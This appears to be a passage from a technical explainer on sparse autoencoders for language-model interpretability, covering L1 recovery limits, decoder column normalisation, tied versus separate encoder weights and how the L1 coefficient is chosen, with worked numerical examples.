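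L1 may still work beyond these limits, because coherence is a worst-case measure and a single pair of nearly identical directions makes it high. For random directions, compressed sensing theory gives a much looser limit. The number of dimensions needed grows only in proportion to k log(m/k), where k is the number of active latents and m is the number of directions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested sparse recovery on synthetic data and found that it began to work when the number of dimensions, n, was roughly 2k ln(m/k). By that rule, 512 dimensions and 4,096 directions would allow about 60 active latents instead of 12. A trained dictionary isn't random, so the true figure for an autoencoder is unknown.

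Real activation vectors are also unlikely to be exact sums of a few directions. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) showed that recovery can be stable despite noise, but again only if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure.

### When L1 picks the denser code

Outside the theorem's range, the L1 solution can be wrong even without noise. Take five directions in three dimensions. The first two are perpendicular, and the other three each make an angle of 30° with the diagonal between them, evenly spaced around it:

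- d_1 = (1, 0, 0) and d_2 = (0, 1, 0)
- d_3 = (0.61, 0.61, 0.5)
- d_4 = (0.92, 0.31, −0.25)
- d_5 = (0.31, 0.92, −0.25)

Let x = d_1 + d_2 = (1, 1, 0). The sparsest code sets the first two latents to 1 and has an L1 norm of 2. But setting the other three latents to 0.544 each also gives (1, 1, 0), because the third coordinates of their directions cancel. This second code has an L1 norm of 1.63, the lowest of any code that reconstructs x exactly. If the language model had represented two features along d_1 and d_2, minimising L1 would leave both of their latents inactive and activate three that correspond to no feature in the model.

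The L1 penalty favours latents whose directions are better aligned with x, and three of these at low activation can have a smaller total penalty than two less well-aligned ones at full activation. One unit of d_4 supplies as much as 0.92 units of d_1 and 0.31 units of d_2, a total of 1.22 units, but adds only 1 to the L1 norm. The total is the same for d_3 and d_5. Changing λ does not help. In the LASSO version of the problem, d_3, d_4 and d_5 are the only active latents at every λ small enough for any latent to be active.

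The irrepresentability condition from statistics rules out this kind of mistake by limiting how strongly inactive directions may correlate with the active ones. When the active directions are perpendicular and the latents are positive, the dot product of every inactive direction with the sum of the active ones must have an absolute value below 1. Here the dot product is 1.22, so the condition fails. Chaudhry and colleagues state that overcomplete dictionaries for language models necessarily violate the condition. The high coherence they measured is a better argument for a violation than overcompleteness alone, since the earlier dictionary of three directions is overcomplete and still satisfies the condition when only d_3 is active.

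### What carries over to the autoencoder

All of this assumes a fixed dictionary and a procedure that finds the best code for each input, but an autoencoder learns its dictionary, and its encoder computes each code in a single pass.

Learning the dictionary makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. Swapping two columns of the best dictionary, along with the matching latents, leaves the loss unchanged. But in the average of the two versions, both columns equal (d_1 + d_2)/2, so the dictionary can no longer represent the two directions separately. Without convexity, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best dictionary, even with unlimited data and training time.

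Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that one can rewrite the joint problem in a convex form if the dictionary is wide enough, but this takes up to N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points. For the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used, that upper limit would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ latents.

The encoder is the other weak point, because it computes each latent independently of the others. For the earlier x = (0.9, 1.2) and three directions in the plane, the LASSO solution with λ = 0.8 is (0, 0, 1.1). An encoder that applies soft thresholding to the readings 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 returns (0.5, 0.8, 1.1), because x overlaps with all three directions. Iterative LASSO solvers begin with a step of this form, usually a smaller one. They then subtract what the active latents already account for, threshold again and repeat until the first two latents have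 dropped to zero. Bengio and colleagues call this competition between causes "explaining away" and note that autoencoders' encoders lack it.

A trained encoder can do better than this by using rows that differ from the dictionary directions, but it cannot avoid every error. Since d_3 = 0.6d_1 + 0.8d_2, any row's dot product with d_3 is 0.6 times its dot product with d_1 plus 0.8 times its dot product with d_2. If the third latent is active on d_3 at strength 1, it must therefore also be active on either d_1 or d_2 at strength 1.4, whatever its row and bias. By contrast, the coherence theorem guarantees that basis pursuit gets all of these single-direction inputs right.

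In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that an encoder made of one linear map and a fixed nonlinearity must get some sparse codes wrong, even when compressed sensing guarantees that they can be recovered. The result assumes that inputs can contain any combination of up to K features, with K at least 2. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's outputs fill a space with no more dimensions than the activation vector has, which is too few to place all the sparse codes correctly. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap because the encoder amortises, or spreads, the computation of inference over the whole dataset. The theorem covers all sparse combinations, so an encoder could still do well on those that are common in its training data.

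In tests on small artificial datasets with 16 sources, 8 dimensions and 3 active sources per input, solving for each code separately gave codes that correlated with the true ones over 10% better than the autoencoder's did. The result was less clear on activations from GPT-2. A sparse coding method with 100 steps per batch had a higher reconstruction error than the autoencoder (0.070 against 0.061 in normalised units), but it had fewer effective latents, and they were about as interpretable as the autoencoder's. O'Neill and colleagues had not optimised that method for the scale of the experiment.

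A better encoder could fix only one of the two losses, so it matters which does more damage. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated them using synthetic data with a known dictionary. Given that dictionary, FISTA, a fast iterative solver for the LASSO, recovered codes with a correlation of at least 0.95 to the true ones, on problems with up to 10,000 latents. Sparse autoencoders, including the ReLU version, did much worse. When the researchers kept the autoencoders' learned dictionaries but replaced the encoders with FISTA, the results did not meaningfully improve, because the learned directions were themselves substantially wrong.

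Running FISTA during training as well, so that it shapes the dictionary, worked better at up to about 500 latents, but its correlation dropped to about 0.3 at 10,000. The true dictionary is unknown for real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, so the group could only compare how well classifiers worked on the resulting codes. Average accuracy over eight text datasets was 95.8% with FISTA's codes, 94.6% with codes from an autoencoder that keeps the k largest latents, and 95.6% with the raw activation vectors.

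## Why must the decoder columns have a fixed length?

The arguments for L1 in the last section assumed that every dictionary direction has length 1. But an autoencoder learns its directions, and the L1 penalty doesn't keep them at that length. Unless their length is constrained, training can push the penalty towards zero without switching off any latents.

### The loophole

For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z), because scaling by a positive number doesn't change a number's sign. Now take any latent, divide its encoder row and encoder bias by 10, and multiply its decoder column by 10. The latent's value drops to a tenth on every input, and its contribution to the reconstruction becomes

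(f_i/10) × (10 d_i) = f_i d_i,

which is what it was before. The output is the same, and the latent is active on the same inputs, so L0 is the same too. The only thing that changes is the latent's L1 penalty, which is now a tenth of its old size.

In the earlier worked example, the active latents had the values 1 and 2, the reconstruction error was 0.4, and the penalty with λ = 0.8 was 2.4. Dividing both latents by 10 and multiplying their decoder columns by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the total loss from 2.8 to 0.64. Using a factor of 1,000 instead cuts it to 0.4024. The loss approaches 0.4 but never reaches it, so there is no best solution, because lengthening the columns further always lowers the loss.

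The same rescaling works for every autoencoder of this kind. If an autoencoder has reconstruction error E and penalty P, rescaling by a factor c > 0 changes its loss to E + P/c, which approaches E as c grows. Even the useless dictionary of neuron axes and their negatives could get a loss arbitrarily close to zero, because it reconstructs its input exactly.

If the decoder columns had no fixed length, gradient descent would lengthen them. An active latent stops growing when an error of λ/2 remains along its column's direction. The gradient with respect to the column is −2f_i(x − x̂), so a descent step then lengthens the column, and the loss falls at a rate of λf_i per unit of added length.

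### Resetting the columns

The simplest remedy is to divide each column by its length after every training step, as Bricken and colleagues did at first. Cunningham and colleagues use a single matrix for both the encoder and the decoder, so normalising its rows fixes the lengths in both.

The choice of length 1 is only a convention. If every column had length 2, each latent would be half as large for the same contribution to the reconstruction, which has the same effect as halving λ.

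An upper limit on column length also closes the loophole, since only longer columns reduce the penalty. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes a suggestion from Adly Templeton and colleagues to let columns have any length up to 1. The penalty favors lengthening a column to the limit if its latent contributes to the reconstruction, so a short column can help identify an unproductive latent. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues expected no systematic effect on performance and kept the exact constraint for simplicity.

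Another version builds the constraint into the forward computation. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) stores columns of any length but divides each by its length before using it in the reconstruction. The stored length then has no effect on the output, so the gradient has no component along the column.

### Removing the parallel part of the gradient

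When the stored column is the one that the decoder uses, the gradient usually does have such a component. It would lengthen or shorten the column, and the reset then undoes that change. Bricken and colleagues therefore remove it before the step. If g is the gradient for a column d_i of length 1, they replace it with

g − (g·d_i) d_i,

which is perpendicular to the column and can only turn it.

For plain gradient descent this makes almost no difference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, expand the reset in powers of the step size η and get

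(d_i − ηg)/‖d_i − ηg‖ = d_i − η[g − (g·d_i) d_i] + terms in η² and higher.

Resetting the length therefore already removes the parallel part, up to an error that is tiny for small steps.

With Adam, however, the order matters, because Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and divides the first by the square root of the second. If Adam receives the raw gradient, both averages include the part that the reset later undoes. Adam rescales each entry of the column separately, so this part can change the direction the column turns.

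The second latent of the worked example shows how badly this can go. Its column is (0.6, 0.8), its value is 2 and the remaining error is (0.2, 0.6). On Adam's very first step the running averages contain only the current gradient, so every entry moves by the full step size, here 0.01, and only the signs matter:

| | Raw gradient | Parallel part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−0.8, −2.4) | (0.64, −0.48) |
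| Adam's step | (+0.01, +0.01) | (−0.01, +0.01) |
| Column after the reset | (0.602, 0.799) | (0.589, 0.808) |
| Reconstruction error (0.400 before) | 0.402 | 0.390 |

With the raw gradient, the column turns the wrong way and the error goes up. This example is extreme because later steps average over many gradients and a real column has hundreds of entries. Bricken and colleagues report a "small but real reduction in total loss" from removing the part of the gradient parallel to the column.

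The reset is still needed after projection. In the right-hand column of the table, Adam's rescaling has put back a little of the parallel part, and the length before the reset is 1.002. Even an exactly perpendicular step makes a column slightly longer, by Pythagoras' theorem, and Costa and Tolooshams note that this drift can build up over a long run. The usual procedure uses both projection and the reset, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) still does.

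### Letting the lengths vary and penalising them

In April 2024, Anthropic dropped the constraint and changed the penalty instead. For one activation vector, the new loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1‖d_1‖ + f_2‖d_2‖ + … + f_m‖d_m‖),

where ‖d_i‖ is the length of column i. Dividing a latent by 10 and multiplying its column by 10 leaves f_i‖d_i‖ unchanged, so there is nothing to gain from rescaling. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, call this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty.

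The new loss has the same optimum as the old one. To see this, take any autoencoder with free lengths and rescale each latent as follows:

- multiply its encoder row and encoder bias by ‖d_i‖
- divide its decoder column by ‖d_i‖
- leave the decoder bias alone.

The result has columns of length 1 and latents equal to f_i‖d_i‖. It produces the same output, and its ordinary L1 penalty equals the weighted penalty of the original. Every loss that free lengths can reach is therefore also within reach of columns of length 1. The converse holds too, because an autoencoder with columns of length 1 is just a special case of one with free lengths. The two problems have the same lowest loss, and rescaling turns a best solution of one into a best solution of the other. (A column of length zero can't be rescaled, but it contributes nothing and adds no penalty, so one can replace it with any unit direction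 and a latent that is always off.)

Anthropic applies the same rescaling after training to simplify its analysis code, a step often called folding. Suppose a trained latent has the encoder row (0, 10), the bias −2 and the column (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1. On the centred vector (2.4, 2.2) from the worked example, the latent's value is 22 − 2 = 20, and it contributes 20 × (0.06, 0.08) = (1.2, 1.6). Folding gives the row (0, 1), the bias −0.2 and the column (0.6, 0.8), which are those of the second latent in the worked example. The value is now 2 and the contribution is still (1.2, 1.6).

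An autoencoder trained with columns of length 1 may need folding as well. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* standardises the activation vectors before training and later builds the reverse operation into the weights. This changes the column lengths, so it normalises the columns again and rescales the encoder to compensate.

### Why an equivalent loss can train better

Anthropic believed that letting the lengths vary and weighting the penalty was the most important change it had made since *Towards Monosemanticity*. With large dictionaries, the old setup had often led to a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. The new setup worked with up to several million latents, and fewer than 1% were dead at the end of training, without resetting any dead latents. But Anthropic also made other changes to the training method, and it gave no separate figure for the effect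 of this one.

If the optimum is the same, any benefit has to come from how training reaches it. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can respond very differently to gradient steps of the same size. Costa and Tolooshams show that, for a given gradient perpendicular to a column, a gradient step turns the column by an amount inversely proportional to its length. Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size, so a short column can turn faster than a long one under Adam too.

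Anthropic's recipe starts with random decoder columns of equal length and sets the encoder to the transpose of the decoder. It suggests a length of 0.1 in most cases and a default learning rate of 0.00005. In 512 dimensions, a step that moves every entry by 0.00005 has a length of about 0.0011, which can turn a column or row of length 0.1 by up to 0.65 degrees. Folding this starting point gives columns of length 1 and encoder rows of length 0.01, which compute the same thing, but one step can now turn a row by about 6.5 degrees and a column by only 0.065. With free lengths, the encoder and decoder start out learning at similar speeds, and each column can turn more slowly as it grows. This is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but Anthropic did not test it.

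The short initial columns also keep the first reconstructions close to the size of the input. With m random columns of length 1, a matching encoder and zero biases, the initial output is about m/(2n) times the input. For 131,072 latents in 512 dimensions, that factor is 128. With columns of length 0.1, it drops to 1.28, because both the latent and its column are ten times smaller. The factor still grows with m, which fits Anthropic's observation that larger dictionaries start with a higher reconstruction error.

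The lengths of the decoder columns can affect which directions training finds, as well as how fast it finds them. Costa and Tolooshams analyse two active latents in a simplified autoencoder with tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. When the columns have length 1, a small enough gradient step never increases the overlap between their directions. When the lengths are free and the directions are at an acute angle, Costa and Tolooshams can guarantee this only if the two squared lengths add up to more than 2/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions. Two columns of length 0.1 are far below this threshold, so they may turn towards each other at first.

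The closest thing to a separate test is in *Jumping Ahead*, where Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained two versions of the Gated autoencoder on the language model Gemma 2 9B. This successor design decides whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. The first version used the ordinary L1 penalty with columns of length 1 and periodically reset its dead latents. The second used the length-weighted penalty, started its columns at length 0.1 and did no resetting. Both reached a similar trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. But at one of the three layers tested, about 40% of the first version's latents were dead despite the resets, while the second version avoided the problem without resets. The second version also let an extra loss term train the decoder, which the first did not, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that the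 length-weighted penalty mainly makes training more reliable, rather than improving the trade-off when training goes well.

Results from two designs without an L1 penalty also suggest that free column lengths aren't better in general. The JumpReLU autoencoder penalises L0, which rescaling can't change, so it doesn't need a constraint on column lengths. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that removing the constraint left its trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction unchanged. For autoencoders that keep only the k largest latents, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) calls fixing the lengths optional but finds that it slightly improves the reconstruction error.

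### Comparing two autoencoders

Before folding, the effect of a latent value depends on the length of its decoder column. A value of 5 adds a vector of length 5 if the column has length 1, but one of length 0.5 if the column has length 0.1. This matters particularly when researchers set a latent to a chosen value to change a language model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the same coefficient can be a stronger intervention in one dictionary than in another.

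| Comparable without folding | Comparable only after folding |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error and loss recovered | Latent values, including averages and maxima |
| L0, and how often each latent is active | The plain L1 norm |
| Angles between decoder columns | Lengths of encoder rows, and encoder biases |
| The order in which one latent ranks its inputs | The value to which a researcher sets a latent |

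The length-weighted L1 norm already equals the plain L1 norm of the folded autoencoder, so it doesn't need folding. The quantities on the right also depend on the units of the activation vectors, so two groups that scaled their data differently before training have to undo that scaling too.

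## Should the encoder and decoder share their weights?

Fixing the length of a latent's decoder column doesn't constrain its encoder row, which can point in quite a different direction. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by tying the weights, which makes each latent's encoder row and decoder column the same vector. Bricken and colleagues trained separate encoder and decoder matrices, and most later work has done the same.

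### The case for a single direction

Cunningham and colleagues expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as, or very similar to, the direction that defines it. If a feature is a direction in activation space, the obvious way to measure it is by how far the activation vector extends along that direction.

Tying also roughly halves the memory, which would save about 67 million numbers in the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained.

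The third reason concerns interpretation. With separate matrices, "the direction of this latent" could mean either its encoder row or its decoder column. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) notes that researchers use the encoder to detect concepts and the decoder to steer the model, changing its behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. But a description based on the texts that activate a latent describes its encoder row, and may be a poor guide to what adding the decoder column will do.

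If all the features are at right angles, tying the weights should do no harm. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves a version of this for a toy model. For any autoencoder whose latents each correspond to a single feature, some tied autoencoder of the same size has reconstruction error and rate at least as low, where rate measures how much information is needed to describe the code.

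### Detecting one of two similar features

Nanda's distinction between detecting and representing a feature matters when directions overlap. Suppose the decoder has learned two features with directions d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. A tied encoder uses the same two vectors as its rows, so when the input is d_1, it computes 1 for the first latent and 0.8 for the second, even though the second feature is absent.

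A separate encoder can use these rows instead:

e_1 = (d_1 − 0.8 d_2)/0.36 = (1, −1.33)

e_2 = (d_2 − 0.8 d_1)/0.36 = (0, 1.67)

Subtracting 0.8 d_2 makes e_1 perpendicular to d_2, so the first latent ignores the second feature. Dividing by 0.36, which is 1 − 0.8², brings its reading of d_1 back up to 1. With no biases, the latents are:

| Activation vector | Tied encoder | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
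| d_1 | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| d_2 | (0.8, 1) | (0, 1) |
| d_1 + d_2 | (1.8, 1.8) | (1, 1) |
| 2d_1 | (2, 1.6) | (2, 0) |

The decoder turns the tied encoder's first code into (1.64, 0.48) instead of (1, 0). A bias of −0.8 would set the second latent to zero on d_1, but it would have the same drawbacks as the biases in the pentagon example.

However, the separate encoder amplifies noise. Its first row has a cosine of only 0.6 with d_1 and a length of 1.67. If the activation vector contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension, the noise in the first latent's reading has a standard deviation of 0.17 instead of 0.1. The problem gets worse as the feature directions get closer. For two directions with cosine c, the row has length 1/√(1 − c²) and a cosine of √(1 − c²) with its own decoder column. At c = 0.95, the length is 3.2 and the cosine is 0.31.

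Removing one overlap can also make another worse. For a third feature with direction (0.6, −0.8), a tied encoder row for the first latent gives 0.6, but e_1 gives 1.67. A row of 512 numbers can be perpendicular to at most 511 independent directions, but each latent in a dictionary of 4,096 may overlap with 4,095 others. Separate rows therefore help most when a few close neighbours cause most of the interference.

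A tied autoencoder can also avoid the interference by learning different directions. Two tied latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct both features exactly. But the second feature now activates both latents, at 0.8 and 0.6, for an L1 norm of 1.4 instead of 1. The second latent's direction also matches neither feature. *Broken Latents*, a post on toy models of sparse autoencoders, describes this as a general bias. Tied latents can reduce interference only by becoming orthogonal, so training pushes them strongly toward orthogonality.

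### What happens in trained autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues found that their trained encoder was not the transpose of the decoder. Their main example is three latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One responds mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. The latents' decoder columns point in similar directions. Their encoder rows do too, but with larger angles between them, which the researchers thought helped the autoencoder distinguish the three cases.

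In a comment published alongside the work of Bricken and colleagues, Nanda reported that the median cosine between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column was 0.5 in his replication, an angle of 60 degrees. He took this as evidence against tying the weights. If a single neighbour caused the whole angle, then by the formula above, that neighbour's column would need a cosine of 0.87 with the latent's own. Several more distant neighbours could together have the same effect.

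Cunningham and colleagues tried both designs. On the residual stream, tying the weights did not reduce performance. On MLP layers it sometimes did, and separate matrices kept more latents alive. They did not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that activations after an MLP's nonlinearity tend to have a non-zero average, and their autoencoder had no decoder bias to account for it. With tied weights, an encoder row cannot change direction to avoid that average without also changing the matching decoder column.

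More recently, Brzozowski and Chung compared tied and untied weights on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents. Tying led to fewer dead latents but worse reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues saw nearly the reverse, although on a different part of the model and with a much smaller dictionary. The finding that tying does no harm on the residual stream therefore doesn't seem to hold in general.

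Some researchers still tie the weights. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does so in an autoencoder that keeps only the k largest latents, on the grounds that tying makes training more stable and the latents more coherent.

### When separate rows hide a feature

Nanda's measurement shows that encoder rows and decoder columns diverge during training when their weights aren't tied, but the resulting latents aren't necessarily better. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes a case where they are worse.

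Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" along g = (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" along s = (0, 1). The second feature is present only when the first is, so the possible activation vectors are g and g + s. With one latent for each feature, the word "short" activates both, for an L1 norm of 2. Separate weights allow a cheaper solution:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column | Value on g | Value on g + s |
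|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Second | (0, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 |

Both vectors are still reconstructed exactly, but the L1 norm on "short" drops from 2 to 1.41. The first latent now looks like a detector for words starting with S, yet it does not activate on "short", which is an example of feature absorption. Absorption here requires the second latent's encoder row to differ from its decoder column, because with tied weights that row would be (0.71, 0.71) and the latent would also activate on g alone.

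In the post's experiment, an autoencoder with four latents had to recover four features that lay at right angles in 50 dimensions. When one feature occurred only together with another, separate weights led to absorption, while tied weights recovered all four directions. Tied weights also worked with ten overlapping features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect.

The rows in this table are exactly what the earlier formula gives for two columns with a cosine of 0.71, so absorption cannot be distinguished from careful detection of two similar features using the autoencoder's weights alone. The difference is whether the language model has a feature along (0.71, 0.71) or only one along (0, 1). Nanda's cosine of 0.5 and the tilted base64 rows are consistent with either explanation.

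In the comments below the post, one reader called separate weights a "weird hack" but said that tying them makes the latents much less sparse on real activations, and that the latents found with separate weights are mostly interpretable. The post's author replied that extra sparsity is no benefit if it comes from absorption, and asked for a known case in which separate weights find the right representation and tied weights do not. Nobody in the thread gave a specific one, but the two features with a cosine of 0.8 are such a case, at least in theory.

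The toy result did not carry over well to a real model. *Broken Latents* reports that tied autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B still had problems resembling absorption. These used JumpReLU, a variant of the ReLU with a threshold below which a latent is zero. The post looks for an explanation in the number of latents:

- With eight latents for four independent features, the tied autoencoder found the four features and left the other latents unused. The separate one used a spare latent for a combination of two features.
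- With five latents for 20 independent features, both designs recovered the same five features correctly.
- When a feature without a latent of its own always accompanied two of those five, the tied latents for the two absorbed part of it. Each also picked up a negative component of the other.

According to the post, sparse autoencoders trained on language models "almost certainly" have too few latents. If so, tying the encoder and decoder weights removes one way of mixing features but leaves another.

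### Starting together and drifting apart

A compromise that has become common, and that Anthropic's April 2024 recipe uses, is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and then train the two matrices separately. This gives up the memory saving of shared weights, but each latent's encoder row and decoder column still match at the start of training.

Bricken and colleagues had started with standard random weights. Two independent random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 in absolute value, so a latent would at first respond to one direction and write an unrelated one. Its activity would barely improve the reconstruction, and the L1 penalty would push it down. If the encoder instead starts as the transpose of the decoder, each latent initially writes along the direction it detects. The decoder's random columns are also nearly orthogonal,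 so no encoder row yet has a close neighbour to tilt away from.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) include a similar step in what they call the standard recipe. They initialize the encoder as an approximate left inverse of the decoder, so decoding a set of latents and then encoding the result roughly returns the original latents.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, describe the transposed start as making each latent a matching "detector" and "writer". They tested how it affects agreement between training runs that differ only in random seed. Their first autoencoders, trained on MNIST (a set of small images of handwritten digits), had 1,568 latents and an L1 sparsity penalty. Some runs also penalized the encoder and decoder weights, using either their absolute values (L1)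 or their squares (L2).

| Start | Penalty on the weights | Columns with a close match in another run | Live latents shared between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | None | 3.6% | 0% |
| Separate | L1 | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Separate | L2 | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Transposed, unit columns | None | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Transposed, unit columns | L1 | 51.6% | 14.1% |
| Transposed, unit columns | L2 | 42.9% | 22.5% |

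A close match means a cosine above 0.7. A latent counts as shared only if it has the same partner when the runs are matched by their rows as when they are matched by their columns, with both cosines above 0.7. A latent is live if its row and column have a cosine above 0.1.

Without a weight penalty, starting the encoder and decoder as transposes of each other and constraining the columns to unit norm raises the share of closely matching columns from 3.6% to 48.3%. Hardly any latents meet the stricter test, which requires the rows to agree as well. The study made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the transposed start.

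The L2 penalty can be seen as a soft form of tying. When the columns have a fixed length, the sum of their squared weights is constant, so the penalty affects only the rows. The shortest row whose dot product with its own column is 1 is the column itself, with a squared length of 1. The tilted row e_1 from the earlier example has a squared length of 2.78, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the other terms by more than it increases the penalty.

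Jedryszek and Crook then used the residual stream of Pythia-70M to train autoencoders that keep only the k largest latents. They initialized every encoder as the transpose of its decoder and used unit-norm decoder columns, so these experiments test the weight penalty but not the initialization. With the L2 penalty, the proportion of live latents shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Some latents also formed a cluster whose encoder rows and decoder columns nearly matched, as one would expect from soft tying. But in BatchTopK autoencoders, which limit the number of active latents across a whole batch, the cosines between rows and columns generally fell.

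The penalty also made the dictionary much smaller, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 latents live at k = 40. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from this reduction, but they did not compare the result with an unpenalised dictionary of the same size. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These figures include only latents for which a language model produced a valid explanation, and the model failed to produce one for 115 of the 300 penalised latents sampled.

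Brzozowski and Chung's aligned training restricts the encoder differently. It fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder row and decoder column at 1 throughout training. If the column has length 1, the row must be the column plus some vector perpendicular to it. The perpendicular vector can tilt the row away from neighbouring latents' columns without changing how strongly the latent responds to its own. The row e_1 = (1, −1.33) meets this condition, since it is d_1 plus (0, −1.33).

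Brzozowski and Chung chose the value 1 because a single latent without biases can reconstruct its input exactly only if the dot product is 1. In existing autoencoders, they found one group of latents with values near 1 and another with values near 0. Latents with higher values were more likely to reappear in a second dictionary (correlation 0.65) and somewhat easier to interpret (0.32). Bricken and colleagues had already used the same dot product, along with the bias and how often a latent is active, to separate their rarest latents from the rest. Almost none of these rare latents were interpretable.

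With ReLU autoencoders of about 4,000 latents, standard training left roughly 20% of the latents dead, and aligned training left almost none. Aligned training also improved reconstruction at the same L0, and runs with different seeds learned more similar columns. Full tying gave worse results in the same study. But the constraint does not rule out absorption, because the encoder and decoder weights of each latent in the "starts with S" example also have a dot product of exactly 1.

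## How is the L1 coefficient chosen?

A larger L1 coefficient λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. No formula gives the best compromise, so researchers train several autoencoders with different values of λ and compare the results.

### A price for activation

The coefficient λ sets how much the squared error must fall for an increase in activation to lower the loss. With λ = 0.8, raising a latent by 0.1 lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.08. The same tradeoff applies to averages over the dataset. If we plot the lowest reachable average error against the average L1 norm, the best autoencoder for a given λ lies where the curve has a slope of −λ. Raising λ moves it to a steeper part of the curve, with less activation and more error.

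The right value of the L1 coefficient λ depends on the scale of the activations. If we multiply every activation vector by 10 and rescale the autoencoder to match, the L1 norm rises by a factor of 10, but the squared error rises by a factor of 100. We then have to multiply λ by 10 to get the same autoencoder as before. A value from a paper on another model, or even another layer, can therefore be badly wrong, even if both autoencoders sum the error in the same way.

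A borrowed value of λ can miss the target L0 by a wide margin. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained autoencoders on the changes that fine-tuning makes to a language model's activations, with a target L0 between 20 and 50. On the raw data, λ = 0.0002 left 7,941 latents active, λ = 0.1 left 2,957, and λ = 10 left only 7.5. After the inputs were rescaled to a standard size, λ = 0.15 gave an L0 of 31.

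Anthropic's April 2024 recipe multiplies the dataset by a single constant, chosen so that the average length of a vector is √n. The squared entries then average about 1. This is meant to make λ have the same effect for transformers of different sizes. The suggested default is λ = 5.

This works only approximately. With λ = 5, an active latent stops growing when an error of 2.5 remains along its direction, for any n. That error is 11% of the average length in 512 dimensions, but only 4% in 4,096. The smaller share is appropriate if the number of active features grows in proportion to n, because each feature then keeps about the same strength after scaling. Such growth is plausible, but the scaling doesn't guarantee it.

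### Tuning λ when the true features are known

Conjecture's interim report tested different coefficients on artificial data, where one can check the dictionary against the directions that generated the data. *Explaining Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a post that restates the study, gives the main sizes: 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and about 15 million samples. Conjecture made the data as follows:

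1. Draw 512 random directions of length 1 to serve as the true features.
2. For each sample, draw 512 correlated numbers between 0 and 1 to serve as the features' probabilities of being active. The correlations make some features tend to occur together.
3. Reduce the probabilities exponentially along the list, so that some features are much rarer than others, and rescale them to keep the average at five active features.
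4. Use these probabilities to decide which features are active, give each a random strength, and add up their directions.

The measure of success was the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For each true feature g_j, one finds the dictionary direction with the highest cosine similarity, then averages over the features:

MMCS = (1/512) × Σ_j max_i cos(d_i, g_j).

A perfect dictionary scores 1, and 512 random directions would score about 0.19. Latents left over after the matching don't affect the score, so a dictionary with many duplicates can still score 1. Conjecture acknowledged this weakness.

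With 512 latents, the autoencoder recovered the features well for coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. When the coefficient was too low, the reconstruction could be good even though the directions were wrong, so reconstruction error alone was not enough to find the right range. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as true features also worked, but larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients.

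Part of that last result arises because Conjecture's loss divides the L1 term by the number of latents, a choice Lee Sharkey regretted in a later comment. Doubling the dictionary halves the penalty on each unit of activation, so the coefficient has to double just to keep λ constant. The plots therefore exaggerate how much λ itself needs to rise.

Because of the division, the range of good values, 0.03 to 0.3, is equivalent to 0.00006 to 0.0006 for a penalty on the summed latents. If Conjecture also averaged the error over the 256 dimensions, the equivalent range with both the error and the latents summed is 0.015 to 0.15. The width of the range is more useful than its endpoints, because it shows that λ could be several times too high or too low on this data without much harm.

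### Three signals for real data

A language model's true features are unknown, so Conjecture looked for signs of a good L1 coefficient that don't depend on knowing them.

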